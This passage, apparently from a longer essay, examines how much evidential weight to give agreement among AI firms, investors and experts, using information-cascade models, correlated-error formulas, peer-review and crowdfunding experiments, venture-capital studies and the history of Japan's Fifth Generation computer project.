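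Bengio has no AI product whose price rises when people are frightened, so advertising doesn't explain his warning. But fear of AI presumably helped LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, secure commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany in October 2026. Bengio had changed his mind before LawZero existed, though. He says that motivated reasoning led him to dismiss such risks for years, because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, until ChatGPT made them too difficult to dismiss.

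Bengio's example shows that someone can reach the alarming conclusion without a share price to protect. It doesn't show that Altman and Amodei reached it independently of their commercial interests. That hardly matters to a reader who has heard Bengio's case, because the two executives' speeches would add little to it even if they were completely sincere.

### Google DeepMind's modest report and its confident chief

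Firms sometimes play down their own progress, and readers may be inclined to trust them more when they do. Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

The next month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis in August, sounded different. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug later AI systems.

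Investors would have preferred the November statement. In October they had balked at Alphabet's spending on AI, and that spending sounds more worthwhile if the lab's models speed up their own development. So the modest October statement went against Google's interest with investors.

With regulators it was the other way round. The October finding of no large acceleration was convenient, because it came from an assessment of the risks of automated AI research, where a large acceleration would have been a reason for more precautions and perhaps a later release. Kavukcuoglu's remark was awkward, because AI that improves itself is what many critics most want to stop. He seems to have been aware of this, since in Al Bayan's Arabic version of the Financial Times interview he stressed that Google would never give up human oversight entirely, for fear of losing control.

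So each statement suited its most likely readers, who were regulators and safety researchers for the report and investors for the interview. Neither deserves extra trust as a statement against interest, but the October report deserves somewhat more weight because it is a formal risk assessment with written findings that others can question.

The two statements may also both be true. If AI makes a tenth of the work ten times as fast, the whole project takes only 9% less time, but the people who do that tenth will feel that everything has changed. Kavukcuoglu gave a second explanation in the same interview. He said there had been no sudden transformation, and that the lab had made the right bets six or seven months earlier, which were gradually producing results.

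### The people who stay

Readers hear about nearly all the employees who resign with a public warning and almost none of those who decide to stay, because only the resignations are news.

At a hypothetical firm with 2,000 researchers, each has a 0.3% chance of resigning in public protest this year if the firm's work is very dangerous, and a 0.2% chance if it isn't. That means six expected resignations in the dangerous case and four in the other. At least one is almost certain either way, so the news that somebody has resigned has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02 in favor of danger. Ten resignations would have a ratio of about 8, if the researchers decided independently. The number of resignations and the size of the staff matter much more than how moving any one resignation letter is.

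But staying doesn't show that the other 1,990 think the work is safe. Hubinger stayed despite putting the risk of extinction above 10%. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as they could, even if they saw a decent chance of everything going out of control. Others may stay for the salary, or because they disagree with him.

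In a letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio told staff at AI firms who truly prioritise safety that it was time to leave. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety work inside the firms was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He was also recruiting for LawZero and similar groups, which he said lacked time and "people like you".

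If many people followed the call to resign, insiders' opinions would become harder to interpret. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried and 100 of those leave. The worried share of the staff falls from 30% to about 22%, even though nobody has changed their mind and no model has become safer. A journalist who surveyed the lab before and after might wrongly report that researchers had become less worried.

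Some of those who remained might then really become less worried. They would hear fewer objections at lunch, and they would have to explain to themselves why they hadn't left. Bengio's account of his own past suggests how this could happen, since he believed what he needed to to keep doing work he loved. The 100 who left would be free to speak, but they would no longer see unreleased models, so their knowledge would soon be out of date. To find out whether people had changed their minds, the journalist would have to question the same 1,000 people both times, including those now working in Montreal.

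## When many institutions agree, how much evidence is that?

In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave the UN Security Council similar warnings about AI. These count as three pieces of evidence only if each man would have been less likely to join in if the warning were false. Likewise, if five firms back a forecast only because a sixth did, their support gives no further evidence to a reader who already knows about the sixth.

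### Gurus and their followers

Goldman illustrates the problem with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more about whether it is true by hearing a thousand followers repeat it. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose X believes a claim H, and Y then turns out to believe it too. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not-H)]

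The first bracket measures how strongly X's belief alone supports H, and the second measures what Y's belief adds. If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 40% of the time whether or not H is true, because 0.4/0.4 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. For example, Y might be a second eyewitness, or might have heard X's reasons, looked for objections X had missed, and found that those objections failed. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no link between two experts could treat them as independent. Goldman disagreed, because the same third party often influences people who work in the same field.

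### Choosing whom to follow

David Coady rejects Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2007) and defends, with qualifications, "going by the numbers". Alves and Posselt explain his main example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. You hear a forecaster predict a cold day, and then learn that several sensible people who know her record believe her. They can't forecast the weather themselves, but they may be good at judging forecasters, so their trust is a reason to trust her more.

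Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, or useless, meaning right 50% of the time. Her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9, which raises a listener's credence from 50% to 65%. A follower who has studied her record then adopts the prediction. He had a 90% chance of trusting her if she was good and a 30% chance if she was useless, so his agreement raises the ratio to about 2.6 and the listener's credence to 72.5%. More followers like him could raise it further, but never above 80%, because the most they can show is that she is good.

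Barnett's *Belief Dependence* proposes to reconcile Goldman and Coady by asking whether the listener could have predicted the agreement. In his example, Chad copies from Beth in a logic exam. If you knew beforehand that Chad would copy Beth whatever she wrote, you learn nothing new from his answer. If you knew only that he would find out how good she was and copy her if satisfied, you learn from his answer that he judged her good enough. But if you had already heard that he was satisfied with her ability, you again learn nothing new from his copying.

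Chad's agreement is worth more if he checks the answer itself. Suppose the question has two possible answers and Beth is right five times in six. The chance that their shared answer is right depends on what Chad did:

| What Chad did before agreeing | Chance that the answer is right |
| --- | --- |
| Copied Beth blindly | 83% |
| Checked Beth's answer, with a 50% chance of correcting any mistake | 91% |
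| Solved the problem alone, being as good as Beth | 96% |

If an investment fund studies an AI firm's managers and accounts before buying shares, its decision to buy is a reason to trust the managers' forecasts of next year's sales. It is a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts about AGI, unless the fund has some record of picking people who turn out to be right about AGI.

### Agreement without copying

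People's opinions can depend on each other in this sense even if nobody has copied anybody. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. One woman uses an equally reliable method based on head movements. They say a chicken is male, and she says it is female. Barnett argues that a bystander should think the two answers equally likely, because everyone using the strut method was bound to give the same answer. Similarly, ten analysts who extend the same chart of AI test scores by two years will all name about the same date, and they will all be wrong if the trend changes.

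Philosophers have also disagreed about why independence is valuable. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén calls experts autonomous if their colleagues' verdicts don't directly influence their own, though they may listen to their colleagues' arguments. A doctor giving a second opinion is autonomous in this sense if they set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and look only at the symptoms and test results. Dellsén offers a proof that, other things being equal, experts' agreement is more reliable when they are more autonomous.

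Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects to the proof's assumption that both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true. Experts who are less independent agree more often overall, so the assumption implies that all their extra agreement is about false claims.

When institutions are less independent, their agreement can be either weaker or stronger evidence. Suppose half of all claims are true, and an independent group unanimously accepts 40% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It accepts 25% of all claims, and its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose a less independent group unanimously accepts 35% of all claims. If it accepts 40% of the true ones, it must accept 30% of the false ones, and its ratio is only 1.3. If it instead accepts 10% of the false ones, it must accept 60% of the true ones, and its ratio is 6. Probability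 theory doesn't determine which case is more realistic.

Wright thinks independence is valuable because people with different skills notice different mistakes. Ten identical experts working separately check the same evidence ten times. Two experts with different knowledge may do better by talking to each other, since together they can rule out an error that neither would catch alone. On this view, if a chip engineer, an economist and a hospital manager all expected AI to transform medicine within five years, their agreement might be better evidence than that of ten machine-learning researchers, even if the three had discussed the question with each other.

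### How an information cascade starts

Coady thought Goldman's principle pointed towards an important truth, which he found in economists' work on information cascades. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people could end up making the same mistake by copying one another, even if none of them cared about fitting in.

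Suppose firms decide one after another whether to back a technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm does private research, which gives the right answer two thirds of the time. It can see earlier firms' decisions but not their research results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the firm tosses a coin.

1. The first firm follows its own research. Suppose it backs the technology.
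2. The second firm infers that the first firm's research was favourable. If its own research was favourable too, it backs the technology. If not, the two findings cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the second firm also backs the technology. The chance of two such decisions is 5/9 if the technology is good and 2/9 if it is bad, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Unfavourable research by the third firm would have a ratio of only 2 in the other direction, so the third firm should back the technology whatever its research found.
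4. The fourth firm knows this, so it learns nothing from the third firm's decision. It has the same evidence to go on as the third firm had and does the same thing. So does every later firm.

If the first two firms make different decisions, their research must have pointed in opposite directions. The third firm then starts afresh, as if it were the first. The possible outcomes for each pair of firms are

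- both right: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9
- both wrong: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9
- one of each: 2/9

A cascade starts as soon as a pair of firms agrees, so the probability that it is wrong is 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 2/7 (29%). There is a 95% chance that one has started by the time four firms have decided. If 11 firms judged independently and then voted, the majority would be wrong only about 12% of the time. The firms' research is equally good in both cases, but in a cascade most of it never affects a decision.

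A thousand firms in a cascade therefore provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which is slightly stronger than one firm's research (2) and weaker than two firms' research (4). A cascade is also easy to break, so a whole industry may change its position when the evidence has changed only a little. One published unfavourable study as good as a single firm's research would lower the overall ratio to 1.25, and the next firm with unfavourable findings would then act on them.

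A single respected firm can start a cascade if it decides first. Suppose everyone knows that this firm is right 80% of the time. Its decision then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which outweighs the second firm's own research, so the second firm copies it, and so does every later firm. Even a thousand later endorsements add no evidence to the first, so a reader would do better to ask what the first firm knew.

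### Anderson and Holt's experiment

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory on students in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held the reverse. Six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Later students heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the balls others had drawn. A correct guess earned $2, and each group played 15 rounds.

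In 56 rounds of the version with these urns, the earlier guesses favored one urn strongly enough to outweigh a ball that pointed to the other. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds (73%). Some cascades were wrong because the first students happened to draw misleading balls and later students followed them despite having better evidence themselves.

These students knew exactly how reliable a ball was as evidence, but no firm knows that about its own research. They also couldn't show one another the balls or wait to see what happened. Firms can publish their results, and customers can try a new chatbot, so a mistaken belief that the chatbot works well probably won't last long. A cascade about AI in 2045 could last for decades, because nobody can observe the outcome until then.

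### How ten endorsers can count as two

Most real endorsers neither copy each other completely nor judge alone. Suppose n people each estimate the year in which AGI will arrive. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average estimate is then

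σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler examined how dependence between sources limits their combined value in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Ten endorsers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred would count as 1.98, and no number of them could count as more than 2. At that correlation, someone who has heard from ten endorsers gains more from one equally accurate person who thinks independently than from another ninety endorsers like the first ten. If the correlation were only 0.1, the original ten would count as 5.3.

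The formula holds only if everyone is equally accurate, every pair's errors are equally correlated, and the errors tend to average out to zero. It also applies to numerical estimates, so a reader would first have to work out what date, if any, a hire or an investment implied.

Here r must be the correlation between people's errors, which can be very different from the correlation between their opinions. As Barnett points out, two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met. So we can't infer r just from the fact that AI firms agree. To measure it, someone would have to compare many of the firms' past forecasts with what happened.

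### Other reasons to agree

Firms in a cascade are trying to make the right decision, but managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations, as David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein describe in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, able managers tend to make the same choices because they are all responding to the truth, while poor managers respond to noise. A manager who fails therefore looks incompetent if they went against the crowd, but only unlucky if everyone else failed too. As a result, a manager may join an investment that their own research suggests is bad.

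An anonymous survey could expose this kind of agreement, because managers would have less reason to hide their doubts. It would be less useful for detecting a cascade, whose members sincerely think the crowd is probably right. For that, the survey would need a question about what each manager's own research had found. It might be equally hard to tell why governments copied Japan's computing programme in the 1980s.

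Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), describe claims that gain support through repetition. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so each public mention makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads to more mentions. One of their examples is the 1989 American scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples. Alarm grew quickly after a television report, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of danger was weak. Similarly, a reader who has seen "human-level AI by 2029" in a hundred articles may find it more believable than a date they have seen once, even if all hundred articles were quoting Kurzweil.

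Institutions may also agree because they share good evidence. Astronomers all predict the same eclipse from the same laws of motion, so a second astronomer's prediction adds little to the first, but the eclipse is still almost certain to happen. When ten firms all rely on one study, a reader can learn more by reading the study than by counting the firms.

### How separate are the AI firms?

The leading AI firms have learned a great deal from the same people and papers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, found that language models improve predictably with more parameters, training data and computing power. Several of those researchers, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, then helped found Anthropic. If OpenAI and Anthropic both forecast progress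 by extending these trends, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had relied on different evidence.

But the firms do check one another's findings. In 2022 DeepMind researchers repeated the scaling experiments and concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them. They trained a model a quarter of the size of DeepMind's previous one on more than four times as much text, and it performed better. Researchers who could find that mistake would probably have noticed if scaling didn't work at all, so the firms' agreement is good evidence that more computing power and data have produced better models. No such experiment has tested whether better models will transform courts or hospitals by a given date, so the firms' agreement about that may owe much more to shared assumptions.

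### Circular financing

Money also connects the firms. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia's chips from Microsoft. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that the growing connections made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. The Bank was worried about financial stability, but the same connections make it harder to count each investment as a separate opinion about AI.

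Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI firm, which uses the money to rent a data centre from a cloud company. To build the data centre, the cloud company borrows $10 billion from bond investors and spends most of it on the chip maker's chips. Newspapers could report an investment, a rental contract, a bond sale and a chip order, worth almost $40 billion altogether.

The chip maker judged that the AI firm was worth backing, though it risked less than $10 billion because much of the money came back as sales. The AI firm was spending the chip maker's money. The cloud company judged that its tenant would pay the rent, perhaps partly because the chip maker had just invested. The bond investors may have judged only that the cloud company would repay them. These amount to perhaps two separate judgments about AI, and neither requires a forecast of AGI.

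Bonds have become a large part of AI financing. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimated that the big cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Many investors buy these bonds, but lending to a company like Alphabet mostly shows confidence that it will survive. The lender can expect repayment from advertising revenue if AI disappoints, and gets nothing extra if AI succeeds spectacularly.

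Guarantees have a similar effect. If a large technology company guarantees a data centre's loan, the lender needs an opinion about the company but hardly needs one about AI. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the Bank put the total potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. The financing is so opaque that outsiders often can't tell which loans are guaranteed in this way.

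Even the six companies' decisions may not amount to six independent judgments. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would count as three, and if it were 0.5, as about 1.7. Nobody knows the true correlation. RAND warns that a firm's spending and its own forecast aren't independent, so the forecasts can't be counted as six more judgments. At a correlation of 0.5, a seventh company of the same kind would add only 0.04 to the total. A pension fund that did its own research, invested its own money and sold nothing to any of the others would probably add far more.

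## Does prominent backing predict success or only attract support?

Suppose a famous venture fund backs a start-up, and two years later ten other investors have joined and the start-up is worth $1 billion. The fund may have recognised a good company before anyone else did. Or the other investors may have joined because the fund had, and would have done the same for a worse company. The fund's backing predicted success in both cases, but it was evidence that the company was good only in the first.

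Researchers can tell whether prominent backing predicts success or only attracts support by keeping quality fixed while changing the name attached or the early support. The clearest experiments used scientific papers and crowdfunding.

### One paper under two names

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. For the experiment in Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), *Nobel and novice*, a journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the paper, some saw only Inoua's and some saw no name. The main comparison uses 313 reports from people who had accepted an invitation that named nobody, so the names could not affect who agreed to review:

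| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith (laureate) | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, and even that the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing leads people to judge other things more favourably. They doubt that the reviewers were flattering Smith, because Smith would never learn their identities.

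A reviewer who is unsure about a paper could reasonably give some weight to the author's record, such as a prize. But if an editor who also knows about the prize treats the reviewer's approval as a separate reason to publish, the editor counts the prize twice.

The author's name also changes how strongly approval indicates that a paper is good. Suppose that reviewers who see no name let through 70% of good papers and 35% of bad ones, so a good paper is twice as likely to get through as a bad one (a likelihood ratio of 2). Smith's name made the odds of getting through about 3.2 times as high. If every famous name did the same, reviewers would let through 88% of famous authors' good papers and 63% of their bad ones, and the ratio would fall to 1.4. Inoua's name roughly halved the odds. If every unknown name did the same, reviewers would let through 53% of unknown authors' good papers and 21%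 of their bad ones, a ratio of about 2.5. An investor's approval of an unknown founder may likewise be stronger evidence that the founder's idea is good than approval of a celebrity would be.

The experiment used one paper in one field, so the size of the effect may be unusual. Both authors worked at the same university, so the experiment tested the effect of a person's fame rather than an institution's.

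### Papers from Google and Microsoft

A conference on web search gave researchers a chance to test company names. For *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) split the conference's reviewers into two groups at random, and only one group could see who the authors were and where they worked. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though a few reviews never arrived. The blind reviewers' opinions served as the measure of a paper's quality. Among papers of equal measured quality, the odds of a favourable score from a reviewer who could see the names were

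- 2.10 times as high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook;
- 1.63 times as high if an author was famous in the field;
- 1.58 times as high if the paper came from one of the world's top 50 computer science universities.

A Google author would raise a paper's 30% chance of a favourable score to 47%. Reviewers who saw authors' names were no more generous on average than those who did not, so papers by well-connected authors seem to have gained at the expense of the rest.

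Part of this gap may reflect real quality. Blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (their ratings had a correlation of only 0.38), so blind ratings were a rough measure of quality. If Google's papers really were better on average, a reviewer who ignored the names would still have scored them higher than the blind ratings predicted. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names bid slightly more often for papers from top companies and universities.

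Other experiments have not found a clear advantage for prestigious institutions. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate abstracts and found that the university named on them made little difference. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 1,498 economics papers, which found no significant advantage for authors at top institutions when reviewers could see their names. The evidence that reviewers favour famous people is more consistent. An orthopaedics journal, for example, sent reviewers an invented study that listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and those who saw the names were significantly more favourable.

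### Early support at random

A laureate's name is some evidence that a paper is good, because laureates tend to write good papers. Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues ran experiments on four websites in which they gave early support at random, so that support was not evidence of quality. Healy (2014) describes these experiments in *Success breeds success up to a point*.

Researchers picked 200 new Kickstarter projects that had no donors and gave money to 100 of them, chosen at random. Of the funded projects, 70% later attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The funded projects received an average of 2.49 later donations, while the others received 1.11, so more than half of the later donations to funded projects came only because of the initial gift. Someone who treated each donation as a separate judgment of a project's merit would have been badly misled.

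The researchers also rated randomly chosen product reviews "very helpful". Those reviews then received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the rest. Wikipedia editors randomly chosen to receive an award later received more awards from other editors.

Larger gifts did not help much more. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects with no gift attracted a later donor, compared with 74% of those with a gift from one donor and 87% of those with gifts from four. The difference between one donor and four could have been due to chance.

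On a petition site, a dozen extra signatures had no significant effect. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) tried again with 400 petitions that started with 5 to 59 signatures. They found an effect, but it took about 150 early signatures to attract one more. Perhaps people worry about being the only one to put money into a project, while signing a petition is free.

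The early donors in these experiments were strangers, and a famous backer might attract more support than they did, or less. The researchers measured support from other people, not whether the projects delivered what they had promised. As National Geographic pointed out, early advantages outside an experiment may go to the people who deserve them. If backers choose well, their support is evidence of quality even when it also attracts more support.

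### Partners, grants and the certification effect

Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999), in *Interorganizational endorsements and the performance of entrepreneurial ventures*, studied 301 young biotechnology firms backed by venture capital. Those with well-known partners or corporate shareholders went public sooner and at higher valuations. It is hard to say why, because the partners may have picked the best firms or helped them with money and expertise. Outsiders may also have given the firms more support just because a respected body had backed them, which is called a certification effect. Stuart and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to this transfer of status.

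The researchers' best evidence is that a partner's reputation mattered most when investors knew least about a firm. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* gives two examples. Invitron went public when it was less than three years old, and the researchers' model predicted that having the chemical company Monsanto as a shareholder would raise its value by 91%. Cytogen was six years old and had a similarly respected shareholder, American Cyanamid, but the model predicted a gain of less than 1% because investors could already judge Cytogen on its own record. A forecast about AI in 2045 is more like Invitron, because it has no record yet.

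Investors may still have been right to rely on Monsanto, despite the age pattern. Its scientists could examine Invitron's technology, so its stake may have been the best information investors had. Valuations can't show whether investors were right, because they only reflect what investors believed. Theranos had prominent partners and a high valuation too, but its blood tests did not work as promised.

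A better test would compare firms of equal quality, only some of which had won official backing. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found such firms among applicants for small-business grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, usually about 11 of them, before they knew how many grants there would be. If there were two grants, the firms ranked second and third were probably almost equally good, but only the second got the money.

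In Howell's 2014 draft, winning a first-stage grant of about $150,000 nearly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Firms just above and just below the cut-off were so similar that the grant itself must have made the difference, through the money, the certification effect or both, rather than the officials' skill at choosing.

Howell concluded that the grants probably didn't help firms by certifying them. They helped most when firms were short of money, as we would expect if the cash itself made the difference. That evidence isn't decisive, since firms short of money are often young and unknown, and in the biotechnology study those firms also gained most from a partner's name. First-stage winners could apply for a second grant of $1 million. According to the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research, the second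 grant had no measurable effect except for a small increase in patents. This is some evidence against certification, since winning twice should be a better certificate than winning once. But the comparison is imperfect because nearly 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, and many of those already had venture capital.

Health research may be different. Toole and Czarnitzki (2005), in *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, found that among firms with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, those that completed the second stage were more likely to get venture capital afterwards. They considered this consistent with certification, but firms that can finish a two-year project may simply be better than firms that can't.

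If Howell is right, a backer can greatly improve a venture's prospects even if its name persuades nobody. For example, when an AI firm gives a laboratory free computing power and the laboratory then publishes twice as many papers, the computing power alone may explain the increase.

### Can investors pick winners?

Even professional venture investors find it hard to recognise the best companies. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained the scores that partners at a large and successful venture firm gave each start-up when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in returns. Among start-ups backed by American venture capital from 1985 to 2009, about 55% lost money for their investors, while 6% returned more than five times the investment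 and produced about half of all gross returns. Investors probably could not identify that 6% in advance, since they also funded the rest.

But this doesn't show that the partners had no skill, because they scored only companies they had already chosen. Similarly, entrance marks may barely predict final grades at a university that admits only excellent students, even though the marks would easily distinguish those students from the applicants it rejected.

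Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, could see the rejected applicants too. They studied a small fund in Chicago that considered more than 8,000 young companies between 2015 and 2021, analysed 366 in detail and invested in 114. By March 2024, the companies in its target region, the American Midwest, had raised venture capital as follows:

| What the fund did | Raised at least $1 million | Raised at least $10 million |
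| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysed and invested | 88% | 32% |
| Analysed but did not invest | 61% | 15% |
| Did not analyse in detail | 24% | 7% |

The fund didn't invest in the companies in the second row or lend them its name, yet they did much better than those it had rejected at the start. This is evidence that the fund was skilled at choosing companies, unless they learned something valuable from being questioned. The fund's name probably doesn't explain much of the result in the first row either, since its usual investment was small and it originally described itself as a passive investor.

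Among the companies the fund analysed, it invested in about half of those that went on to raise $10 million and about 27% of those that didn't, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 1.8. Including the roughly 5,000 Midwestern companies it never analysed raises the ratio to about 5.5. If a reader knew only that a company had approached the fund, learning that the fund invested would increase their credence that the company will raise $10 million from 8% to 32%. If they already knew that the company had reached the detailed analysis, the increase would be only from 20% to 32%.

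The same applies to famous forecasters. Publishers, conferences and journalists have usually chosen a forecaster before a large AI firm hires them, and a reader who knows this should use something like the smaller ratio.

Jang and Kaplan mostly measured success by whether other investors put in money, which prominent backing might itself attract. The companies the fund backed were only slightly more likely to survive than those it analysed and rejected (53% against 48%), and that difference could be due to chance. The fund's scores also suggest that impressive founders attract early money more reliably than they build large companies. A high team score predicted that a company would raise $1 million but not that it would raise $10 million, which the product score predicted better.

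### Why people copy the successful

In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that paying attention to prestige usually makes sense. Working out for yourself how to hunt or build a boat is slow and can be dangerous, so people learn from others, preferably the most skilled. They offer skilled people respect and favours in return for the chance to watch them closely. A newcomer who can't yet judge skill can copy the person everyone else respects, which is called prestige-biased learning.

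Suppose half the hunters in a village use a good kind of arrow and half use a poor one. Of those with the good arrow, 40% become respected hunters, compared with 20% of the others. Two thirds of the respected hunters then use the good arrow. A boy who knows nothing about arrows therefore has a 67% chance of choosing the good kind if he copies a respected hunter at random, compared with 50% if he picks between the two kinds at random.

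A boy who imitates a successful hunter can't be sure what makes the hunter successful, so he may also copy when the hunter sets out and what he sings on the way. Copying the song does no harm, but if the hunter gives advice about fevers, the boy may follow that too. Unless good hunters also tend to know about medicine, the advice is no better than anyone else's, though the whole village will listen to it.

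Readers make a similar mistake if Bill Gates's praise for Kurzweil's books persuades them that people will soon live for hundreds of years. The reviewers' trust in Vernon Smith was more reasonable, since his prize was in economics and the paper was about finance.

Prestige can also mislead within a person's own field if the person gained it partly by luck. The Wikipedia editors who received a random award were no better than the others, but they soon had more awards than the others. A newcomer who relied on those awards would be copying people who had themselves copied a random choice, as in an information cascade.

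### From start-ups to a whole technology

Jang and Kaplan's figures concern whether a start-up will raise $10 million within a few years, so a likelihood ratio of 1.8 or 5.5 can't be applied directly to a forecast about AI. Suppose a company says it will build AGI by 2030. It could easily raise the money and fail to build AGI, or run out of money while another company succeeds. If a fund would have been equally likely to invest whether or not AGI would arrive by 2030, its investment is no evidence about that date, however good the fund is at choosing companies.

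Investors often choose between companies based on the same forecast. When two venture firms put $12.5 million each into Google in 1999, Yahoo and AltaVista were already offering web search. The investors were betting that Google would do it better. Their success shows skill, or perhaps luck, in picking a search company. It doesn't show unusual foresight about web search, because nearly everyone in the business already expected people to use it. Likewise, the failure of most start-ups in a field doesn't show that the technology will fail.

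Papers are also an imperfect guide because the experiments with Smith's name and Google's measured what reviewers thought of a paper without checking whether its conclusions were true. The experiments show that a name can change an expert's opinion, but not how often the change makes the opinion less accurate. Names could matter even more for long-range forecasts, since a reviewer can at least inspect a paper's data.

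Choosing which industry to enter, and when, is the part of an investor's job most like forecasting technology. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, by Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, examined whether venture firms that do this well keep doing it well. Each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments predicted a rate of such successes up to 8% higher among its later investments. Much of the early success came from investing in the right places at the right times, but firms that had done this once could not reliably do it again. Their early success also brought them into later funding rounds and larger groups of investors. A venture firm can therefore earn its reputation by entering the right industry at the right time without having any special ability to predict which technology will come next.

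## When did firms and governments lend credibility to visions that failed?

Governments and large companies have sometimes funded technologies that then failed to do what their advocates promised. Other people relied on these backers' judgment, but the backers had often checked much less than those people assumed.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Engineers had defined earlier generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips. The fifth generation would store large amounts of knowledge, draw conclusions from it and communicate with people in ordinary language. Its programs would be logical statements written in languages based on Prolog, and many processors would work through them at once. According to a history published by San José State University,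 the software was supposed to find out what a user wanted and do it.

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who assessed the project as it ended, recalled that its stated goals had included raising "Japan's prestige in the world" and refuting the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' discoveries.

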